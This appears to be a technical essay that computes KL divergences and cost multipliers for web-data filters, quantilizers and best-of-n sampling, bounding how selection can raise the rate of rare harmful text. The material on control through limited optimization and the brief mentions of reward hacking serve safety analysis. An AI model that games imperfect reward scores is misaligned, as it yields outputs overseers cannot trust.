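In *Olmo 3*, removing exact copies reduced 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, an average of 3.02 copies per distinct text. A text with a single copy became 3.02 times as common. The KL divergence could be from zero to log 3.02, or 1.11 nats, depending on how the copies were spread. If every text had about three copies, removing the extras would barely change the distribution of texts. If 99% of the texts had one copy and the other 1% had 203 each, the divergence would be 1.05 nats.

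When a pipeline removes duplicates, the fraction it keeps also depends on the size of the pool. Mohri and colleagues point out that a small random sample contains fewer duplicates than the full crawl. This probably helps explain why DCLM-Baseline kept 2.1% of their sample but 1.6% of the whole pool, a gap of 0.28 nats.

Even the program that extracts text from web pages affects the fraction a filter keeps. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) ran several extractors on the same 10,000 archive files from a 2025 crawl. Resiliparse produced 279.4 billion tokens, 19.5% of them English, and Trafilatura produced 136.7 billion, 26.0% of them English. Keeping only the English text would therefore use 1.63 nats of the KL budget with Resiliparse and 1.35 with Trafilatura.

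Gowtham and colleagues also deleted bad lines from documents instead of rejecting whole documents, which let them keep more text than their stricter versions did. This editing complicates the accounting because an edited page may have had zero probability in the raw distribution, which makes both the KL divergence and the cost multiplier infinite. Treating paragraphs or lines rather than pages as the unit of text avoids most of the problem, since the filter then only selects among units that already existed.

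### What survives

Filters can remove a much larger share of some subjects than of others. Reflection's developers separated mathematics, code and other scientific or technical pages from general English before filtering. They found that a widely used set of rules, at its usual settings, would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each of their final technical collections.

After near-duplicate removal, Reflection's own filters kept 53% of the technical text and 14% of the general English. This raised the technical share 2.9-fold, from 10.8% to 31.3%. The filters used 1.69 nats of KL in total, only 0.15 of which came from the shift toward technical text. The rest came from selecting pages within the two groups, where it is much harder to tell what the filters favored.

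Which pages a filter keeps also depends on the classifier. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a strong language model compared roughly 100 documents in pairs to produce a reference ranking. DCLM's classifier had almost no correlation with that ranking (0.017, where 1 is perfect agreement), while Reflection's classifier reached 0.878. The test favors Reflection's classifier because it was trained on another language model's judgments of quality. Still, with the same cutoff, the two classifiers would probably keep largely different pages.

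### What counts as raw text

"Raw" often means whatever data a developer had before applying their own filters. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) calls the multilingual dataset FineWeb2 raw, although its makers had already cleaned it, and tests filters that keep, for instance, 10% or 20% of it.

A retained fraction measured from already cleaned text leaves out the earlier filtering. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, holds 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb, according to Gohari and colleagues. That is 8.7%, or 2.45 nats. This figure excludes the language selection, near-duplicate removal and quality rules used to produce FineWeb.

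A crawl is also a selection. Reflection's web text came from outside suppliers and what its report calls a high-value subset of Common Crawl. For scientific papers, the developers of *Olmo 3* ran a crawler that started mainly from academic sites, obeyed websites' instructions to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls. And before any crawler arrives, people have decided what to publish. Nobody knows what fraction of human writing survives these steps, so they have no figure in nats. The accounting can still start from the crawl, provided there is evidence that the crawl itself has a low expected hidden cost. (Whether it should start there is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

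That evidence is getting harder to find, because language models now write a good deal of the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. Because AI-text detectors make mistakes, they combined two and corrected for their error rates, using labeled examples and pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. That share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 11.6% on the most central domains in the web's network of links and 27.5% on the least central ones.

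The web of 2021 and the web of 2026 are therefore different raw distributions, and a retained fraction measures distance only from the text that went into the filter. If we trust the raw text because people seldom write dangerous things, that reason applies to about three-quarters of the pages in the latest crawl. For the rest, we need separate evidence about the models that wrote or edited it. Developers probably trained many of those models on filtered text, so some of the "raw" text already reflects an earlier round of selection that nobody has counted.

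Filtering could also raise the AI share. About 24% of pages are AI text, so a filter that keeps a tenth of all pages could in principle keep only AI text. DCLM's classifier was trained partly on synthetic assistant answers, so it might favor AI text, though this is a guess.

### The case for not filtering at all

If Mohri and colleagues are right, developers may eventually have less reason to use these nats on filtering. Mohri and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on their 670-million-token sample and on its five filtered versions, repeating the data as often as necessary. They measured how well each model predicted text from a cleaned web corpus, educational web pages and synthetic texts.

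With little computing power, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. But for models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training, it beat all five filtered versions, even though the test collections contained the kind of text that filters are supposed to favor. For the smallest model, there was no sign that the unfiltered sample would overtake the four more loosely filtered versions.

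DCLM-Baseline left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, so its models may have run out of text. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, and large enough models still did better on the unfiltered sample, given enough training. They also tried adding junk. Strings of random letters did little harm to large models, and extra web documents with their words shuffled eventually helped.

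They suggest that a large model can learn from bad text without this interfering with what it learns from good text. They do not expect this to work for falsehoods that look like good text. For example, a model that reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. In a small check on four academic subjects, they found that web documents supporting the correct answer to an exam question outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. That is reassuring about textbook facts, but it doesn't show how much dangerous advice the crawl contains. A model can predict text very well and still reproduce that advice.

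To test whether the result would hold in a real training run, Mohri and colleagues increased the pool to 10 billion tokens and the models to 7 billion parameters, and compared unfiltered text only with text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text after about one pass through the smallest pool, about three passes through a pool of 2 billion tokens and about ten through the largest. Bigger models needed fewer passes.

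They then extrapolated to the full 240 trillion tokens, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the data. Both assumptions give a crossover near 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations). They estimate that the largest training runs have used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 2,000 times less, and they cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. The projection extrapolates far beyond their experiments, since the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest one they tested. They also tested only one general type of model, with no later training stages, on text from before 2023, which had few AI-written pages.

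Reflection's experiments suggest the same at a more practical scale. Its developers sorted general English text into twenty quality tiers, each with 5% of the tokens, and tested how many of the top tiers to keep. The best number rose from three for the smallest models to six for the largest ones tested. They kept nine for the final model, expecting the trend to continue. This classifier cut uses 0.80 nats of the KL budget, compared with 2.30 for keeping DCLM's top tenth. Gohari and colleagues also chose a loose filter, because removing about 90% of the text would leave too little for long training runs.

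A looser cutoff lowers the cost multiplier only if developers don't then repeat the text they rate highest. Reflection repeated its best English text about twice, compared with an average of about 1.5 times for all the English text it kept. Together, the classifier cut and the repetition made the best text about 3 times as common, while the quality selection in *Olmo 3* made its best text up to 12.6 times as common.

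With more computing power, developers should therefore remove less text with quality classifiers, and later perhaps with rules like RefinedWeb's. But more computing power is no reason to stop removing text for safety or privacy. Reflection, for example, filtered harmful content and personal information out of its pretraining data, and a developer with 10^30 FLOP might well do the same.

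## What happens when a quantilizer is run on top of filtered text?

When a quantilizer runs on filtered text, the filter's cost multiplier is multiplied by the quantilizer's, and their KL divergences add. In the medical-advice example, the filter raised the share of dangerous advice from one document in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If that advice scores in the top tenth, a 0.1-quantilizer raises its share to one in 100 outputs.

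These calculations assume that sampling from the language model is the same as drawing a random text that passed the filter, but real models only approximate the filtered distribution.

### Why the divergences add

Let Q be any distribution that gives probability only to texts the filter kept. For those texts P_A(x) = P(x) / q1, so

Q(x) / P(x) = (Q(x) / P_A(x)) × (1/q1)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Averaging over Q then gives a KL divergence on each side, while log(1/q1) stays as it is because it is the same for every text:

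KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P_A) + log(1/q1)

Now let Q be a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q2 of the filtered distribution. It makes any text at most 1/q2 times as likely as it was in the filtered text, where it was at most 1/q1 times as likely as in the raw text. Therefore

expected c under Q ≤ (expected c under P) / (q1 × q2)

Neither proof uses the scores, so the figures would be the same even if the filter ranked texts by their resemblance to helpful explanations and the quantilizer ranked them by expected profit.

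The DCLM-Baseline pipeline kept 2.1% of the tokens in Mohri and colleagues' sample. If we treat it as a hard filter and run a 0.01-quantilizer on the result, the total divergence is 3.86 + 4.61 = 8.5 nats and the cost multiplier is 1 / (0.021 × 0.01), or about 4,760. Ignoring the filter gives 4.6 nats and a multiplier of 100. Those figures are correct relative to the filtered text, but too low if the evidence of safety is about the raw text.

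A designer who wants a total multiplier of 100 relative to the raw text can solve for q2 instead. The filter uses a factor of 48, which leaves a factor of 2.1, so the quantilizer must keep the top 48% of the model's outputs. The filter uses 3.86 nats of the 4.61-nat KL budget, leaving 0.74. With a target multiplier of 40, sampling from the model without a quantilizer could already exceed the target.

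The divergences add exactly only because a hard filter multiplies the probability of every kept text by the same factor. With a soft filter, the first stage's contribution depends on which texts the second stage picks. At α = 8, the filter that Gao rebuilt has an estimated divergence of 1.53 nats, but it multiplies the frequency of documents with a classifier score of 1 by 14.6. If a later quantilizer picks only from those documents, the first stage contributes log 14.6 = 2.68 nats, so adding 1.53 would underestimate the total by more than a nat. It is safer to combine the stages' maximum multipliers, because their product is still an upper bound on how much the two stages together can raise any text's probability.

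### Counting the texts behind each output

The combined multiplier is also the average number of raw texts processed per output. A filter that keeps 2.1% of texts processes about 48 for each one it keeps, and a 0.01-quantilizer can work by drawing 100 kept texts for each one it returns.

One way to run a quantilizer is to draw outputs from a model until one reaches a score threshold, then return that one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) analyze this method, which they call rewind-and-repeat, in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If each draw has probability w of reaching the threshold, the method takes 1/w draws on average, and its KL divergence from the model's distribution is exactly log(1/w). Setting the threshold so that the top fraction q2 of the model's outputs reach it gives a q2-quantilizer, apart from ties.

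The same calculation works for both stages at once. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* points out that sampling until a result falls in a chosen set gives a KL divergence of minus the log of the set's probability. Here the set is the raw texts that would pass both the filter and the quantilizer's threshold. Its probability is q1 × q2, so the total KL divergence depends only on that product.

A developer who has set a threshold without knowing w, the fraction of outputs that reach it, can still estimate the divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that if a run stops at draw number M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals log(1/w) on average. A run that stops at the fourth draw gives an estimate of 1.83 nats, and one that stops at the first draw gives zero. Single runs are noisy, but their average converges to the true divergence.

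If a procedure draws M texts on average and returns one of them, it can't make any text more than M times as likely, whatever rule it uses to choose among the draws, even a malicious one. This is because it can return a text only if that text is drawn, and the expected number of times a text is drawn is M times its original probability.

### What the extra risk buys

Two rounds of selection have the same combined multiplier whether or not they select for the same thing, but the results can be very different.

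If both stages rank texts by the same score, they act as a single quantilizer with fraction q1 × q2, since the top tenth of the top hundredth is the top thousandth. If the two scores are independent, the filter doesn't change the distribution of the quantilizer's score.

Suppose the later score follows a normal distribution and is measured in standard deviations above the raw average. The average score of the top fraction q is then the height of the bell curve at the cutoff, divided by q. This average is 3.37 for the top 0.1%, where the cutoff is 3.09, and 1.75 for the top 10%.

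The table compares filters that keep the top 1% of raw text by one score, each followed by a 0.1-quantilizer that uses a second score. The two scores are jointly normal with the correlation shown. The last column gives the multiplier that a single quantilizer would need to get the same average second score if it ran directly on the raw distribution.

| Correlation between the scores | Average later score | Cost multiplier of the two stages | Multiplier of a single quantilizer with the same average |
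|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.37 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.88 | 1,000 | 190 |
| 0 | 1.75 | 1,000 | 10 |
| −0.5 | 0.21 | 1,000 | 1.1 |

When the two scores are unrelated, the two stages have a combined multiplier of 1,000 but do no better on the later score than a single quantilizer with a multiplier of 10. When the scores have a correlation of −0.5, the filter removes most of the texts that the quantilizer would have selected, and the two stages together barely beat the raw average.

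The single quantilizer always does at least as well as the two stages together because, by Taylor's optimality theorem, no strategy with the same cost bound has a higher expected score. The second stage is optimal if the base distribution is the filtered text. If the base distribution is the raw text, the two stages together are one of many strategies with a multiplier of 1,000, and generally not the best, because the filter removes some texts that would have scored high in the second stage and keeps others that score low.

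In practice, the filter's scores and the quantilizer's scores can be nearly unrelated. In Reflection's test, for instance, the DCLM classifier's scores had almost no correlation with a strong language model's ranking of documents. A quantilizer that used the language model's judgments would then gain almost nothing from the filter's 2.30 nats.

However, this comparison leaves out most of the reasons for filtering. Developers filter because it gives them a better model when computing power is limited, and assuming a perfect model hides that benefit. A filter can also save a lot of sampling later. When the two scores are the same, reaching the top 0.1% takes an average of 10 draws per output with the filter and 1,000 without it, because the developer has already done the other hundredfold search once, before training.

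The multiplier of 1,000 is also an upper bound. If a harm is unrelated to the filter's score, only the quantilizer can make it more common.

### Best-of-n

In *best-of-n* sampling, a system draws n outputs from a model and returns the one with the highest score. This is simpler than a quantilizer because it needs no threshold. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, picking the best of 64 answers gave better results than reinforcement learning.

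Because it chooses one of n draws, best-of-n has a cost multiplier of at most n. Its KL divergence is lower than log n. To see why, give every output a rank u between 0 and 1, where 0.9 means that it scores higher than 90% of the model's outputs. One draw has a rank of at most u with probability u, so all n do with probability u^n. The highest rank therefore has density n × u^(n−1), which reaches n at the very top. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write the best-of-n distribution in this form, as the original distribution reweighted by rank. Averaging the log of the density gives

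KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Researchers had often used this formula as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues used a model with two equally likely outputs to show that it is only an upper bound. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2^n. The better output's probability starts at 50%, so it can at most double, and the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. At n = 100 the formula gives 3.62 nats.

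The formula assumes that the n draws are nearly always different. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is off by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 100 is at most 0.02 nats. The error can be much larger for short factual questions. When Beirami and colleagues tested a version of Google's Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", which have few plausible answers, the formula was already loose at around n = 20.

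The addition rule holds for any distribution confined to kept text, so it also covers best-of-n. Best-of-100 on a model of DCLM-Baseline text diverges from the raw text by at most 3.86 + 3.62 = 7.48 nats, about one nat less than the 0.01-quantilizer. Both have a cost multiplier of at most 4,760.

| n | KL of best-of-n, at most | KL of a 1/n-quantilizer | Cost multiplier of both, at most | Average score, best-of-n | Average score, 1/n-quantilizer |
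|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.30 | 10 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 4.61 | 100 | 2.51 | 2.67 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.37 |

(The average scores are for a normally distributed score, in standard deviations, and leave the filter out.)

Best-of-n has a lower divergence because it doesn't always return a top output. With n = 100, there is a 37% chance that none of the draws comes from the top 1%, and the system then returns something worse. The very best outputs still become 100 times as likely. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives bounds for the family of Rényi divergences, which ranges from the average log ratio (KL) to the largest log ratio. For best-of-n, the bounds rise from log n − (n − 1)/n for KL toward log n for the largest log ratio.

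Which method looks better therefore depends on whether they are compared at equal KL divergence or at equal multipliers. Gui and colleagues compared methods by win rate, the share of the time that an output scores at least as well as a fresh draw from the original model. They found that best-of-n comes within one percentage point of the highest possible win rate for any given KL divergence. Best-of-10 wins 91% of the time, while a quantilizer with the same divergence wins 88%. But that quantilizer has a multiplier of only about 4, and one with a multiplier of 10, the same as best-of-10, wins 95% of the time. Comparing at equal multipliers makes more sense for someone worried about rare hidden harms, and the quantilizer is then better, as Taylor's theorem implies.

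Letting the number of draws vary changes little. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies best-of-Poisson, in which the number of draws is random with rate λ. By its formula, the top-ranked outputs become λ + 1 times as likely.

None of these limits makes the score more accurate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) warns that best-of-n can favor bad answers if the reward model is reliable only on the model's typical outputs, and proposes lowering the scores of answers about which the reward model is uncertain. The multiplier limits how often such answers appear, if they were rare to begin with.

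### Does a filter that runs once count only once?

A developer runs the filter once, before training, but its multiplier applies to every output because each output is a new draw from the filtered distribution.

Giving many answers doesn't change the bound's multiplier if their harms simply add up. Suppose a system gives T answers. The expected harm of each is at most 1/(q1 × q2) times that of a raw text, so the expected total is at most 1/(q1 × q2) times the expected total for T raw texts. If the multiplier is 4,760 and a thousand raw texts would do one unit of expected harm, a thousand outputs would do at most 4,760 units. The multiplier is the same for a million outputs.

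The factor can be much larger if the harm depends on several outputs together. Suppose a programmer requests three modules of a program separately, and an intruder can break in only if all three contain a certain weakness. In raw text, one module in 10,000 has it. With q1 = q2 = 0.1, the multiplier is 100, so up to one module in 100 can have it. The expected number of weak modules can then rise 100-fold, but the chance that all three are weak can rise from one in 10^12 to one in a million, a factor of 100³. In general, a harm that depends on all T outputs can become (1/(q1 × q2))^T times as likely.

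The growth in risk depends on how many outputs the harm requires. If the intruder needed any three weak modules out of a thousand, the risk would grow by a factor of about 100³, rather than 100^1,000, as long as weak modules remained rare.

Taylor identified the same weakness in quantilizers that make repeated choices. One remedy is to quantilize the whole series at once. The system draws complete sets of three modules, ranks the sets by total score and picks at random from the top tenth. The quantilizer's factor of 10 then applies once instead of three times, so the combined multiplier falls from a million to 10³ × 10 = 10,000. The filter's factor still applies three times, because each module is a separate draw from the filtered text.

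That remedy also reduces the benefit. With normally distributed scores, choosing the three modules separately raises their total score by an average of 5.3 standard deviations of a single module's score, compared with 3.0 for choosing them as a set.

If all three modules are part of a single document, the filter's factor applies only once, because a filter that keeps or drops whole documents raises the probability of any document by at most 1/q1, however many modules it contains. Quantilizing over such documents would bring the multiplier back to 100. So the exponent depends on the number of separate draws, and a system that assembles a long piece of work from many short outputs has a much weaker guarantee than one that writes it as a single output.

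Repeated selection can also happen within a single output. Beirami and colleagues discuss blockwise best-of-n, in which the system generates several candidates for the next stretch of text, keeps the best, and continues from there. They report that it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with a tenth as many candidates as ordinary best-of-n. But the multipliers compound across steps, so choosing the best of 4 at each of 10 steps can make a particular output up to 4^10, or about a million, times as likely. The KL divergence is at most 10 × 0.64 = 6.4 nats, and a hard filter with that divergence would have a multiplier of only about 580.

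### Bits of optimization

OpenAI describes KL divergence as a measure of how much optimization has taken place. The DCLM-Baseline filter accounts for 5.6 bits and a 0.01-quantilizer adds 6.6, for a total of 12.2 bits, about as much as picking the best of 4,760 candidates.

Some critics have used this reading to argue that quantilizers add nothing new, because a q-quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can output only log2(1/q) bits. If some excellent strategy has a description n bits long, then about one in 2^n random strategies will carry it out, so a quantilizer with a fraction slightly smaller than 1/2^n will do as well. Conversely, an optimizer with about n bits of output can number a long list of random strategies and output the number of the first one in the top 1/2^n. Researchers have long considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its output, and many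 doubt that it would be enough. The critics conclude that quantilizing deserves the same doubts.

The critics are right if any strategy with a short description is fairly common in the base distribution, as the first half of the argument assumes. A disastrous plan with a 12-bit description would then have a probability of about one in 4,000, and 12 bits of selection could make it nearly certain. This doesn't contradict Taylor's bound, because the expected cost of such a base distribution is high even before selection.

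When the base distribution is human writing, a plan can be short and still very improbable, because people almost never write it. Suppose a kind of harmful text has a raw probability of one in a billion, or about 30 bits. After 12.2 bits of selection, its probability is at most one in 210,000. What a given number of bits can achieve depends on the base distribution. Twelve bits are enough to select the best of several thousand web pages, but getting a particular three-letter word from random lowercase letters takes about 14.

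This reply also depends on counting the filter. A designer who subtracted only the quantilizer's 6.6 bits would put the limit at one in 10 million, which is 48 times too low.

A second problem with treating the total as an amount of optimization is that the bits may have gone toward different goals. When the scores were unrelated, the two stages used 10 bits but had the same effect on the later score as a single quantilizer using 3.3 bits. OpenAI cautions that "not all nats are equal", though it was comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Gui and colleagues found large differences in the length of models' answers that their KL estimates did not reflect.

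Whether to add the filter's nats depends on the question. In settings such as summarization, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning could usually reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Matching that with best-of-n would take about 60,000 draws. Those 10 nats measure how strongly training optimized one imperfect reward, so 3.86 nats for an earlier filter should not be subtracted from them, because the filter selected on a different score. For a bound on hidden cost relative to raw text, however, the filter counts in full, whatever it selected for. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty offers no such bound, since a small divergence still allows a very large multiplier on the probability of some outputs, as in the heavy-tailed cases that Kwa and colleagues analyzed.

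## Does the corpus-wide figure hold for a trained model answering a particular prompt?

The corpus-wide figure generally does not hold for a trained model answering a particular prompt. A filter that keeps a tenth of raw text can make harmful text at most ten times as common in the corpus as a whole, but the factor for a particular prompt can be much higher or lower. A trained model also gives some probability to text that the filter removed, and a quantilizer that runs on the model can select exactly that text.

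### The retained fraction for a single prompt

For a prompt x, only the raw texts that begin with x matter, and the *local retained fraction* q1(x) is the share of them that the filter keeps. The filter is still a hard filter on these texts, so the earlier formulas apply with q1(x) in place of q1. Every surviving continuation becomes 1/q1(x) times as likely, and the KL divergence for that prompt is log(1/q1(x)).

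Like any other category of text, the prompt itself becomes q1(x)/q1 times as common. Multiplying the two factors gives the corpus-wide one:

(q1(x) / q1) × (1 / q1(x)) = 1 / q1

Taking logarithms and averaging over the kept text gives the earlier split between and within categories, known as the chain rule for KL divergence, with prompts as the categories:

log(1/q1) = (KL divergence of the new distribution of prompts from the old one) + (average of log(1/q1(x)) over the kept text)

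In a hypothetical example, 10% of raw text is textbook-like, and the prompt shows whether a text is textbook-like. The filter keeps 55% of the textbook-like text and 5% of everything else.

| | Textbook-like | Everything else | All text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raw text | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Retained fraction | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| Share of filtered text | 55% | 45% | 100% |
| Cost multiplier | 1.8 | 20 | 10 |
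| KL divergence, in nats | 0.60 | 3.00 | 2.30 |

The average local divergence over the kept text is 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 3.00 = 1.68 nats. The shift toward textbook-like prompts accounts for the other 0.63 nats.

The multiplier for a single prompt can exceed the corpus-wide multiplier of 10. Suppose one in 1,000 raw answers to a non-textbook prompt is harmful, and the filter keeps 50 of every 1,000 answers, including the harmful one. Harmful answers then make up one in 50 of those that survive, a 20-fold increase. In the corpus as a whole, this harmful text becomes only 10 times as common, because the filter also halves the share of non-textbook prompts. That halving doesn't help a user who types such a prompt.

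The average multiplier therefore depends on what users ask. It is exactly 10 if their prompts have the same mix as the filtered text, but 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 if they have the same mix as the raw text. With the raw mix, the average divergence is 2.76 nats. For that mix, it is always at least log(1/q1), and it is higher whenever the filter retains different fractions of the text following different prompts.

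A 0.1-quantilizer that runs on this filtered text has a combined multiplier of 18 for textbook-like prompts and 200 for the others, although the corpus-wide calculation gives 100. To stay within 100 for every prompt, a designer would have to make the quantilizer keep the top 1.8% of answers to textbook-like prompts and the top 20% of answers to the rest.

A longer prompt usually reveals more about whether the filter would have kept the text. For kept text, the local divergence therefore falls on average as the prompt gets longer and reaches zero when the prompt is the whole document. However, if a prompt looks like text that the filter nearly always removes, q1(x) is close to zero and the multiplier can be very large. It is hard to measure q1(x) for real users' prompts because few web pages begin with a question to a chatbot, but there are good measurements by topic.

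### How unevenly real filters treat topics

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts web pages into 24 topics, such as health and sports, and separately into 24 formats, such as news articles and product pages. They drafted the categories by hand, had a large language model label sample pages, and trained small classifiers to imitate its labels. They then sorted 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, which they had already cleaned with rules and deduplicated.

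They filtered this text with two quality classifiers, DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's. The FineWeb-Edu classifier was trained to predict a language model's ratings of educational value. Each filter kept the highest-scoring documents up to a total of 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the text, which gives a corpus-wide multiplier of 6.7 and a divergence of 1.90 nats.

Wettig and colleagues list each category's share of the text before and after filtering. Dividing the second share by the first and multiplying by 0.15 gives the category's local retained fraction.

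| Category | Share before filtering | FineWeb-Edu: retained fraction | FineWeb-Edu: multiplier | DCLM: retained fraction | DCLM: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 58% | 1.7 | 31% | 3.3 |
| Health | 6.5% | 33% | 3.0 | 18% | 5.7 |
| Politics | 7.9% | 16% | 6.2 | 24% | 4.2 |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 3.1% | 32 | 7.8% | 13 |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 3.0% | 34 | 16% | 6.1 |
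| Knowledge articles (format) | 3.6% | 63% | 1.6 | 29% | 3.5 |
| Comment sections (format) | 8.3% | 8.0% | 13 | 22% | 4.5 |
| Product pages (format) | 11.5% | 5.3% | 19 | 3.7% | 27 |

With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the multiplier is five times the corpus-wide figure for entertainment and about a quarter of it for science and technology. Adult content is the most extreme topic. FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept less than 1% of it, for a multiplier of more than 100, but DCLM's kept 18%. Two filters with the same corpus-wide figure can therefore have very different multipliers for the same prompt.

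These fractions are averages, so prompts within a topic will differ too. They also leave out the earlier cleaning, which may have been just as uneven.

By the chain rule, the shift between topics accounts for 0.39 of the 1.90 nats with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 0.11 with DCLM's. The shift between formats accounts for 0.30 with FineWeb-Edu's and 0.24 with DCLM's. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are close to independent in the unfiltered text, so the two shifts should roughly add, to about 0.7 nats for FineWeb-Edu and 0.35 for DCLM. Most of the divergence with both classifiers comes from choosing pages within a given topic and format.

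Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of each filter's benefit comes from changing the mixture of topics and formats. They copied a filter's mixture but picked pages at random within each combination of topic and format, then trained models with about a billion parameters. On nine benchmarks, models trained on the cleaned text averaged 51.6%, compared with 54.2% for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 53.8% for its mixture alone. The mixture alone therefore produced 84% of the classifier's gain. For DCLM's classifier, it produced only 35%.

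Most of the benefit from FineWeb-Edu's classifier came from about a third of its nats. The other two-thirds raised the multiplier for individual prompts but added little to the benchmark scores, at least for small models. The benefit from DCLM's classifier depended much more on picking particular pages.

More recent corpora differ in the same way. Li, Zhou and colleagues (*CuraWeb*, 2026) sorted 50 million documents from each of several corpora into 26 subject areas. The three largest areas made up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu and 26.5% of their own corpus, CuraWeb. They also calculated the entropy of each corpus's distribution over subject areas, which was 4.44 bits for Common Crawl, 4.31 for DCLM, 4.30 for CuraWeb and 3.73 for FineWeb-Edu. If all 26 areas were equally common, it would be 4.70 bits. By this measure, FineWeb-Edu is about as varied as a corpus with 13 equally common areas, and Common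 Crawl is about as varied as one with 22.

Entropy can change little even when the mix of subject areas shifts a lot, and a filter that swapped the shares of two areas would not change it at all. Between the first round of filtering and the final version of CuraWeb, the share of pages about STEM rose from 20% to 34%, while the entropy fell by only 0.12 bits.

Simple rules can be as uneven as classifiers. Li, Zhou and colleagues point out that a common rule against garbled text, which removes pages with too few alphabetic characters, also removes pages full of formulas. They loosened this rule and let pages labeled as mathematics, science or code skip all the rules, so at that stage the local retained fraction for those subjects is 1. Their revised rules kept 87% of documents, compared with 33% for the usual ones.

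Developers can make the corpus-wide figure hold for every topic by using a separate cutoff for each topic and keeping the same share of each. Wettig and colleagues instead used separate cutoffs to reach a mixture of topics and formats that they had tuned for two of the benchmarks. This raised the average score with FineWeb-Edu's classifier from 54.2% to 56.2%, so separate cutoffs need not make the model worse. Prompts within a topic could still have very different multipliers.

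### What the model adds to the bound

A language model learns from filtered text by minimizing its *log loss*, the average negative log of the probability it gave to each token that came next. If M is the model's distribution over whole texts, its expected loss on filtered text is the unavoidable uncertainty of that text plus KL(P_A‖M). The KL term is zero only if M matches the filtered distribution P_A exactly. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an exact match as something to expect only in the limit, as data, computing power and model capacity all grow.

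A trained model gives some probability to text that the filter removed. The filtered distribution gives that text zero probability, so no finite multiple of its probability can equal the model's, and the rule for adding the filter's nats to the quantilizer's no longer applies.

The *total variation distance*, or TV, still allows a bound. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of texts. Going from the filtered distribution to the model moves a total probability of TV from some texts to others. If no text has a hidden cost above some maximum C, this can raise the expected cost by at most C × TV:

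expected c under M ≤ (expected c under P_A) + C × TV

A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q2 of the model's outputs can multiply both terms by 1/q2. Since the expected cost under P_A is at most 1/q1 times that of the raw text,

expected c under Q ≤ (expected c under P) / (q1 × q2) + C × TV / q2

With a TV of 0.001 and a q2 of 0.01, the added term is 0.1 × C, a tenth of the worst possible harm. Suppose a raw text does one unit of harm on average and the worst text does a million. For the DCLM-Baseline pipeline, which kept 2.1% of the tokens in a small sample, the first term is then about 4,760 units and the added term is 100,000.

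Unlike the original bound, this one requires an upper limit, C, on harm. It also limits how selective the quantilizer can be. If q2 is as small as TV, the added term equals C, and the bound is useless because no text's harm can exceed C.

The added term reflects a real risk. Suppose a filter removes every text of some disastrous kind, and the trained model still produces that kind once in 1,000 outputs but otherwise matches the filtered text perfectly. If the disastrous outputs have the highest scores, a 0.01-quantilizer returns a disastrous output 10% of the time. The model's excess loss is −log 0.999, or about 0.001 nats per text, which is too small to notice during training.

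### Why a low training loss is weak evidence

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same example in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* to show that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. A proposed policy and the trusted source can both be close to an imitator while the proposed policy's divergence from the trusted source is infinite. Training makes KL(trusted‖imitator) small, but safety depends on KL(final system‖trusted), which measures divergence in the other direction.

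The same problem affects any comparison between the model's error and the filter's nats. A loss gap of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, while the pipelines described earlier use at most 2.4 to 4.4. These figures cannot be added. The filter's figure, KL(P_A‖P), measures how much likelier the filter made the text it kept, while the loss gap, KL(P_A‖M), measures how much less likely the model makes that text than P_A does. Of the two, only the loss gap limits how much probability the model gives to text that the filter removed. A model that gives such text a total probability d has a gap of at least −log(1 − d), so a gap of 10 nats still allows d to be as high as 99.995%.

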